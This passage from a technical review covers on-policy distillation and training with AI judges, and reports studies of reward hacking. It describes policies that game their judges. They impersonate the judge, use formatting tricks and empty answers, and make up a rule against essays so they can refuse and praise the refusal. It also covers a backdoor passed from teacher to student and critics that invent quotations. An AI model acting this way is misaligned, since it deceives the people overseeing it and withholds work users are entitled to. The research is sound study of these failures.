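Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising a reward on the student's own responses. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1, the token's reward is $\log 3 = 1.1$ when the teacher gives it 0.3, and $\log 0.2 = -1.6$ when the teacher gives it 0.02.

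Unlike an ordinary reward, this one contains the student's own probabilities, so it changes during training. But that doesn't affect the gradient. For a single token $v$, *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) applies the product rule:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} = \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)$$

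The last sum equals $\sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v)$, the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The rest is the usual policy gradient with the log-ratio as a fixed reward, so developers can run distillation on existing reinforcement learning software.

The loss also fits the RLHF objective. Take $\beta = 1$ and a reward of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for a whole response. The reference model cancels:

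$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

That reward is the teacher's implicit reward, as DPO defines it. On-policy distillation is therefore RLHF with the teacher in place of the reward model, although people usually describe it as imitation.

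Each token affects the ones after it, so the exact gradient credits a token with its own reward and those of all later tokens. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern implementations simplify this by counting only the token's own reward, and that frontier training pipelines have widely adopted this practice. The simplified gradient therefore doesn't penalize a token for low rewards it causes later.

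### Whether a student can game a fixed teacher

There is a good argument that a student can't game a fixed teacher. The average reward is minus a KL divergence, so it never exceeds zero, and it reaches zero only when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. A reward model lacks this safeguard, because a strange response may score higher than every good one. In distillation, producing any response too often lowers the average. For example, a student that always gives a response the teacher gives 30% of the time gets an average reward of $\log 0.3$, or about −1.2.

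The argument is correct about the best possible student, but a real student may be unable to match the teacher, and training may not produce the best student possible.

Cui and colleagues compared a run that worked with one that collapsed, both on mathematics problems. In the successful run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model used as the student. In the run that collapsed, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model without assistant training. The table gives results on the AIME mathematics competition.

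| | Accuracy | Responses that hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The second student's accuracy rose a little, but nearly all its responses continued until they hit the length limit. Its training loss converged as smoothly as the first student's.

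To find the cause, Cui and colleagues ranked responses from the untrained students by the average reward the teacher gave their tokens. With JustRL as the teacher, responses near the top were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. The untrained student seldom wrote such responses and the teacher hardly ever did, but training depends on how the teacher scores the student's text. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, when used as teachers, had a bias similar to Qwen3-4B's.

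Repetitive text probably scores well because it is predictable. Once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, both models are likely to give its next repetition a high probability, so the log-ratio is close to zero. In a genuine solution, there are many more places where the two models' probabilities can differ.

The loss can be insensitive to this failure. The two rates of hitting the length limit, 99.4% and 2.1%, require a divergence of at least 3.8 nats per response. Over the student's average of about 8,160 tokens, that minimum is less than 0.0005 nats per token. Even the exact loss for whole responses might not prevent the collapse. If a weak student differs from the teacher by 0.01 nats per token on a genuine solution of 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 10 nats, and looping could have a lower loss.

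Cui and colleagues tried two remedies with the same teacher. Leaving out responses that hit the length limit raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about 10% of responses still contributed to the loss. The same change raised accuracy by 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points with the two larger teachers. Fine-tuning the student before distillation prevented the collapse altogether, and accuracy reached 16.4%, partly because that student was stronger to begin with.

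They also asked whether successful distillation teaches a student to solve new problems. With enough attempts, the untrained student solved 73 of the AIME problems, while the students trained by JustRL and DeepScaleR, another successful teacher, solved 65 and 63. Manual checks found no problem that only a trained student had validly solved. Distillation had made correct answers more frequent without widening the range of problems solved. The models were small and were tested on one kind of task, and more attempts might have changed the counts.

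### Closer to the teacher, further from the goal

Updating a student towards a better teacher can make the student worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. Applying the paper's update rule with a step size of 0.1 gives the last row of the table.

| | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average true reward |
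|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| Student before the step | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Student after the step | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.256 |

The student gives the middling answer nine times as often as the teacher, so the step mainly lowers that answer's probability. Most of the freed probability goes to the worst answer, because the student already gives it often and the best answer rarely. If the student trained until it matched the teacher, it would earn a higher reward than at the start.

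A student that is better than its teacher would get worse by matching the teacher perfectly. Bao and colleagues trained 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics. Whenever the student was larger than the teacher, its best accuracy during training exceeded the teacher's. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest.

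At first, accuracy rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial student. Later it levelled off in some runs and fell in others, most clearly with the smallest teacher. In the runs where it fell, the reward from the teacher kept rising. This is the same kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, though here the later parts of the curves were noisy and no single formula fit them all.

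### A teacher that is itself an imperfect copy

In most distillation experiments, nobody knows the ideal distribution of answers, so researchers can't measure how far the student is from it. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, avoided this problem by using a third model, the oracle, to define a correct answer. They fine-tuned a teacher and a student on a limited number of the oracle's answers, then distilled the teacher into the student. They call it teacher hacking when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher but moves away from the oracle.

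The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, and the teachers and students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million. Training in the main experiment ran for 50 epochs on about 200,000 news articles to summarise. When the teacher's summaries came from a fixed dataset, the student's distance from the oracle on held-out prompts fell and then rose, while its distance from the teacher on the same prompts continued to fall. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this result, because it would also have made the student worse at matching the teacher on those prompts.

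Teacher hacking did not appear when either the teacher or the student wrote fresh responses throughout training, or in the first one to three epochs on fixed data. Variety in the data made a large difference. When the total number of responses stayed the same, using fewer prompts with several responses each made the problem worse. Keeping all the prompts and adding more responses to each reduced it.

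The results also suggest a warning sign of teacher hacking that doesn't require an oracle. On a log-log plot against training time, the distance from the teacher followed a straight line with fresh data but departed from it with fixed data as the hacking began.

Fresh data doesn't always make a teacher safe. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, the student that collapsed wrote new responses in every round. Tiapkin and colleagues first fine-tuned their students on the oracle's answers, a step similar to the preliminary fine-tuning that prevented the collapse in Cui's experiment. They also used forward KL in their main experiments.

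Generating fresh responses and querying the teacher takes a lot of compute. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes a version that uses less, in which developers collect the student's responses and the teacher's probabilities once and reuse them. According to the paper, this reuse makes errors in the teacher's feedback matter more.

### Uncertain and unfamiliar teachers

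At some points in an answer, many next tokens are reasonable, and a good teacher spreads its probability among them. A student trained with reverse KL tends to lose this variety. When Jin and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the teacher's predictions were highly uncertain at 18.5% of tokens and the student's at only 6.8%.

They also report that the reward becomes unstable when the teacher is uncertain. In a toy test with 80 possible tokens, the student could sample only from its ten most probable ones. Its top choice changed 7.3 times on average with a confident teacher and 84.0 times with an uncertain one. The test probably exaggerates the problem. An uncertain teacher puts much of its probability outside any ten tokens, so the student's average reward stays well below zero. The update applies that negative reward directly to the score of whichever token the student samples,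 so the scores of the current ten keep falling relative to the rest. A standard policy gradient would avoid this steady decline.

The remedy adds the forward KL at positions where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats. On six mathematics benchmarks, it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, with the largest gain for the largest student. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

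A teacher that differs greatly from the student causes another kind of instability. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is −13.1. The highest possible reward for a token with that student probability is $\log 2$, or about 0.7, so a few bad tokens can outweigh many good ones. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that a small change in the mix of responses can change the average reverse-KL update by an arbitrarily large amount, but notes that this does not always make training unstable.

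Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*. A Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B student learned steadily from the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher, the student's score dropped and its responses lengthened rapidly within about 100 steps.

They attribute the failure to the feedback from reverse KL, which lowers the probability of a bad token without indicating a better one. Their method still uses the student's text, but at each position it trains the student to predict the teacher's most likely next token, and it adds a reward for correct final answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, the method averaged 45.6% on mathematics, against 25.7% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning with only the correctness reward reached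 43.4%, so adding the teacher gained a modest 2.2 points.

### Checking the teacher against correct answers

The teacher may assign a low probability to a correct solution that uses an unusual method, or a high probability to a plausible mistake. When the problem has a known answer, a simple check would reveal these errors. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check to decide which responses to train on. It keeps a correct response only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and an incorrect response only if the teacher assigns it a lower probability.

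They distilled Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct into the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, the gate raised the average over six benchmarks from 44.0% to 46.9%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it raised the average from 50.9% to 53.7%, compared with 45.6% for the untrained student. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, distillation lowered the student's score from 52.1% to 46.3% at the shorter limit, and the gate recovered less than half the loss.

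The gate can stop the teacher from reinforcing a mistake, but it can't supply a correct answer that the teacher doesn't have. It also makes the check part of the training signal, so errors in the check can affect which responses the student learns from.

### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher has a correct solution in its prompt, and the student learns to give similar probabilities without it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that this training can favour common solutions over equally correct rare ones.

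For a starting model $\pi_0$ and a correct solution $c$ in the teacher's prompt, the best policy for their objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{s(y)/(1+\beta)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad s(y) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of an additional penalty on drift from $\pi_0$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same shape as the optimal RLHF policy, but the reward is now $s(y)$, the average rise in the log-probability of response $y$ from seeing a correct solution.

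Suppose a model's correct solutions use algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%. Putting a solution of either type in the prompt multiplies the model's odds of using that type by four. The solutions in the prompt are the model's own, so three quarters of them use algebra. With $\beta = 0$, the odds of algebra rise from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1. Repeating the process with the new model's solutions raises them to about 16 to 1. If reinforcement learning gives every correct answer the same reward, its optimal policy keeps the odds at 3 to 1, although real training may still reduce variety.

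Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs. They compared self-distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Self-distillation did well on the first attempt but solved few more graphs with further attempts. It solved none of the graphs in a harder test that required less common routes. On science questions, it beat GRPO on the first attempt but again gained little from more attempts. Measuring only first-attempt accuracy would have missed the loss of variety.

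### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also acquire behaviour that does not appear in the training text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on these sequences, which never mentioned cats, sometimes showed a preference for cats as well, an effect called subliminal learning. The experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's output, not on-policy distillation.

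Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

On-policy distillation can also pass on hidden behaviour, at least when someone deliberately arranges it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that used a teacher with a backdoor, which made it behave harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The attackers also put the trigger in some of the training prompts. The student learned the harmful behaviour but became better at refusing harmful prompts that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an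 improvement. Limiting the size of the log-ratios delayed the transfer in some tests but did not reliably prevent it. The attack needed both a compromised teacher and compromised prompts, so it is not evidence that backdoors arise by themselves.

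## AI feedback: how a model becomes the judge, and how it is gamed

In distillation, a teacher rates each token the student writes, whereas in AI feedback, a model called the judge reads a whole response and gives a verdict on it, as a human labeller would. The verdict can be a choice between two responses, a score, or a list of the criteria a response meets.

Using a model as the judge changes the source of the labels, but it doesn't have to change the training objective. In the original form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), developers train a reward model on the judge's comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it, as they would with human comparisons. Other methods drop the reward model. In all these methods, the judge's judgments replace people's as the proxy for a good answer.

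| Arrangement | What the judge supplies | How the policy learns | Separate reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Critiques, then comparisons | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Yes, trained on the comparisons |
| Direct scoring | A score for each response | Reinforcement learning | No, the judge does its job |
| DPO on AI labels | Comparisons | DPO | No |
| Self-rewarding | Scores, turned into comparisons | DPO | No, and no separate judge |
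| Rubrics | A verdict on each criterion | Usually reinforcement learning | Usually not |

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. Their method, *Constitutional AI* (2022), starts from a constitution, a short list of principles in plain language.

The first stage is supervised. A model answers a prompt written to provoke a harmful response, then criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, sometimes several times with different principles. Developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers, so this stage is imitation, with the model's own corrected answers as the demonstrations.

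In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and a judge compares them using a principle and gives the probability that each is better. These probabilities train a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows. Human comparisons still supplied the training signal for helpfulness.

A judge's probabilities contain more information than a single human choice. Let $p$ be the judge's probability that the first response is better, and $\Delta$ the first response's reward minus the second's. The loss on the pair is

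$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. A judge that is 95% sure therefore calls for a lead of 2.9 points. Unless the judge is nearly always certain, its probabilities avoid the problem that unanimous labels cause in DPO.

Bai and colleagues reported that the resulting assistant was less evasive than one trained on human labels of harmfulness, and that crowdworkers found it less harmful. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google found that people liked the output of models trained on AI labels about as much as the output of those trained on human labels. The team also tried using the judge's score directly, without a reward model.

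Developers still train models on written principles. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026 and says its Claude models use it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in 2024, teaches reasoning models the text of a safety specification and uses another model with access to that text to judge their responses.

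### A judge's score as the reward

The simplest method is to prompt a language model to rate each response and use the rating in place of $r_\phi$ in the RLHF objective. Developers then don't need to collect comparisons or train a reward model.

Researchers have to turn the judge's text into a numerical reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses judges that score responses from 0 to 9, and averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If a judge gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4, so responses that would round to the same score can still get different rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead asks the judge for eight separate yes-or-no verdicts and averages them, which reduces random variation.

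The judge also has to run throughout training. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reason before scoring, they needed as many machines for the judge as for the policy.

### AI-labelled pairs and self-rewarding models

DPO only requires a label for which response in each pair is preferred, and a judge can provide it before training starts. The labels in UltraFeedback came from AI, so many of the DPO results in earlier sections already depend on a judge. The judge's mistakes remain in the labels even though neither a judge nor a reward model is used during training.

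In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues used the same model to write responses and to judge them. The model writes several responses to a prompt, then scores each one using a second prompt. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a pair for DPO, and the newly trained model repeats the process. Yuan and colleagues reported that the model got better at both following instructions and judging over successive rounds. They measured instruction following largely with another AI judge, so the result doesn't rule out that the model learned to write responses that AI judges score highly.

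### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric lets the judge check one criterion at a time. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes training in which the model compares its own responses against rubrics to produce a reward for open-ended tasks.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$R(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

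The verdict $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_i$ is negative when the criterion describes behaviour to avoid, and clipping keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Because the formula adds up points across criteria, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 2 points for each of five easier criteria, such as a clear layout. A response that leaves out the warning but meets everything else earns 10 of 15 points, or 0.67. A response that gives the warning and meets two of the easier criteria earns 9 points, or 0.60. Developers can give credit for a group of criteria only when a response meets all of them, which prevents this substitution but gives no credit for partial progress.

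A policy can also exploit the judge's mistakes in applying the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* measures this by counting the criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. But a better judge can't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared a model before and after training on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. If both figures cover the same prompts, the preference reversed on at least 64% of them.

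Some remedies change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes rubric dropout as removing a random subset of the criteria at every step, so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. Its own method is to look for defects in a rubric and repair them before training.

### Small biases under strong optimisation

Earlier work discussed in Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges tend to favour longer and more agreeable answers, and that both people and preference models sometimes choose a convincing answer over a correct one. Zheng and colleagues (2023) also tested whether language models judging chat assistants prefer their own answers, but their data were inconclusive.

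Human labellers are biased too, but their biases vary, and each labeller sees only a small part of the data. A frozen judge repeats the same mistake on every response, and the policy can try hundreds of thousands of them.

The formula for the best RLHF policy shows how much a small bias in the judge can grow. Suppose 5% of the reference model's responses have a confident tone and are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, but the judge scores them 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The best policy multiplies the odds of a confident tone by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Confident responses rise from 5% to 13% with $\beta = 0.1$, and to 89% with $\beta = 0.02$. Many of the experiments below use no KL penalty.

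Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a rubric judge, so they can see when the policy finds a bias and how heavily it exploits it.

### Higher scores, lower accuracy

Mathematics suits these experiments because researchers can hide the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to check the judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, even showed the judge the correct answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used a model of the same size as the judge. The judge only had to compare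 each response with the correct answer and score it from 1 to 5.

Without regularisation, the policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. When the same experiment used a smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then declined. That policy had learned to put unnecessary brackets and formatting tags around its answers, which led the judge to score them wrongly.

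The problem also occurs with larger models. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

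### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

Kenton and colleagues made their judge even weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, and the policy exploited it sooner. A weaker judge makes more mistakes, and a policy much more capable than its judge may also be better at finding them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 policies against different judges, in twelve pairings.

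The judges saw a GSM8K problem and a solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. The second column is the chance that the judge initially scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Ranks correct answer higher | Answers accepted, before → after | Accuracy after 150 steps |
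|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 21% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. Even the best judge accepted fluent solutions with simple errors. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

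Training tended to do less damage to judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start (rank correlation −0.69 over the twelve pairings, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone predicted the damage poorly. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

The evidence on speed is weaker. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy took about 26 steps to halve the rate at which the 3-billion-parameter judge rejected wrong answers, while the 1.5-billion-parameter policy took about 90 steps against the 7-billion-parameter judge. The first judge had the larger lead over its policy, so if a larger lead protected a judge, its rejection rate should have fallen more slowly. A second pair of comparisons pointed the same way, but twelve pairings were too few for Wang to formally separate the two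 explanations.

Nearly all the judges were at least as large as their policies, so the experiment provides little evidence about weak judges overseeing strong models. When correct answers were used as the reward, accuracy rose by 5.4 points for the larger policy but did not detectably improve for the smaller one, so the judge does not always explain the lack of progress. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction.

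### Which flaws a policy finds

A flaw in a judge has no effect on training until the policy produces a response that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They multiply how often the starting policy produces a kind of response by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and call the result exposure.

If 4% of the 256 responses in a training step have a flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the policy receives about 6 undeserved rewards in that step. A second flaw that appears in 0.3% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time yields only about 0.7. The first flaw is reinforced much more because it is more common, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

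Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of empty answer, including stray symbols, bare claims to be correct and fake system messages. Several judges often accepted some of these even with the correct answer for comparison. But the starting policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced them in only 19 of its 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have given less than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step, about one-seventieth of the number needed for exploitation at the levels seen in the experiment.

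They therefore added such answers to the fine-tuning data, each kind at a rate between 0.3% and 4%, before running reinforcement learning. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. In six further runs, they chose two kinds of answer so that the one with higher exposure had either a lower acceptance rate or a lower frequency. The policy exploited the kind with higher exposure first in all six.

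All the exploitation happened on hard problems, probably because Lyu and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO. In a group of eight responses to one prompt, if a share $q$ earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded response has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

which is 2.5 if only one response in the group succeeds and 0.7 if five do. On a hard problem, an empty answer that fools the judge may be the only success in its group, so the update strongly favours it.

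These predictions apply only to the first exploit. In some runs, an answer that the judge accepted even more often later replaced it. The list of 14 kinds also leaves out plausible wrong solutions, such as the one with the faulty sum. A weak policy writes those all the time, so they have high exposure even if the fine-tuning data contains none. This may be why Wang's policies exploited their judges within a few dozen steps without seeding.

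### Judges that reason

Liu and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, a better judge, using gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 responses, and they trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three policies on general instructions against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

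Judges without reasoning led to severe reward hacking at every size, and larger judges only delayed it. The policies reached nearly the maximum score from the training judge while the gold judge's scores fell. A KL penalty didn't prevent this, and neither did rubrics written by the gold judge, although the rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

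Policies trained against reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from the gold judge as well. A developer could not have predicted this from each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed dataset, which was 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 87.8 for the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning.

But Liu and colleagues read the best policy's answers and found that the policy had learned to deceive the gold judge too. Asked for an essay on good habits, it refused, invented a rule against writing essays, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected used this strategy, and the gold judge kept accepting them even after several changes to its instructions to counter it.

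The deception also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers with those of a baseline model in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. This 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% there, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The reasoning judges had been trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, the policies again scored well only with the judge used in their training. One possible explanation is that judges that learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so exploits that worked on them also worked on the gold judge.

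### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues start from the observation that many exploits are fragile. A judge may give a wrong answer a high score only because of some odd formatting, so a small change to the response would lose the reward. They picture such exploits as sharp peaks and steer training towards flatter regions by changing the objective to

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

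where $J$ is the average reward from the judge and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when a small change to the model's parameters would have a large effect on the reward. To estimate its gradient, they compare the gradient of $J$ at the current parameters with its value a short step away. In one experiment this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

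The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the judge's score as the reward and with an exact check of the answer.

| Reward | Policy parameters | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
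| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row. It also helped a little when the exact check was the reward, so not all of its advantage comes from preventing exploitation of the judge. Even with gradient regularisation, the judge's score was a worse reward than the exact check.

The theory behind the method assumes that similar responses have similar true quality, but in mathematics one wrong digit can make a solution worthless. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong, though they saw no such case. A judge's general preference for long answers might create such a region, since the reward would change only gradually with length.

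### Debate

Debate gives the judge some help. Kenton and colleagues had one model play both a generator, which solves a problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favour the generator, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improves both roles at once, while the judge stays frozen.

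Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined without a critic, but with one it peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, and the judge's verdicts continued to track which answers were correct. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stability is more important than the extra two points because, on tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and training should stop.

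Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. That could delay the decline, but it doesn't easily explain the higher peak. The trained critic also seems to matter, because untrained critics did no better than no critic.

Debate only worked when the critic had a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by making up quotations. Letting the generator reply made the judge more accurate, but the generator also used capital letters and accusations.

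Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The two experiments differ in their models, data and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Both used mathematics, and a persuasive argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one on questions of value or taste.

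### When the writer is also the judge

A self-rewarding model judges its own responses, so no outside feedback corrects its errors. If it has learned a false date, it will probably write that date and also accept it when judging. If it does write the correct date, it may rank that response lower, and DPO then makes the false date more likely.

Zhou tested this closed loop on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and learned by DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou used an answer format that suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low and produced many wrong answers that the judge could accept. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When an exact check chose the preferred answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient overall.

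The share of accepted answers is

$$a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

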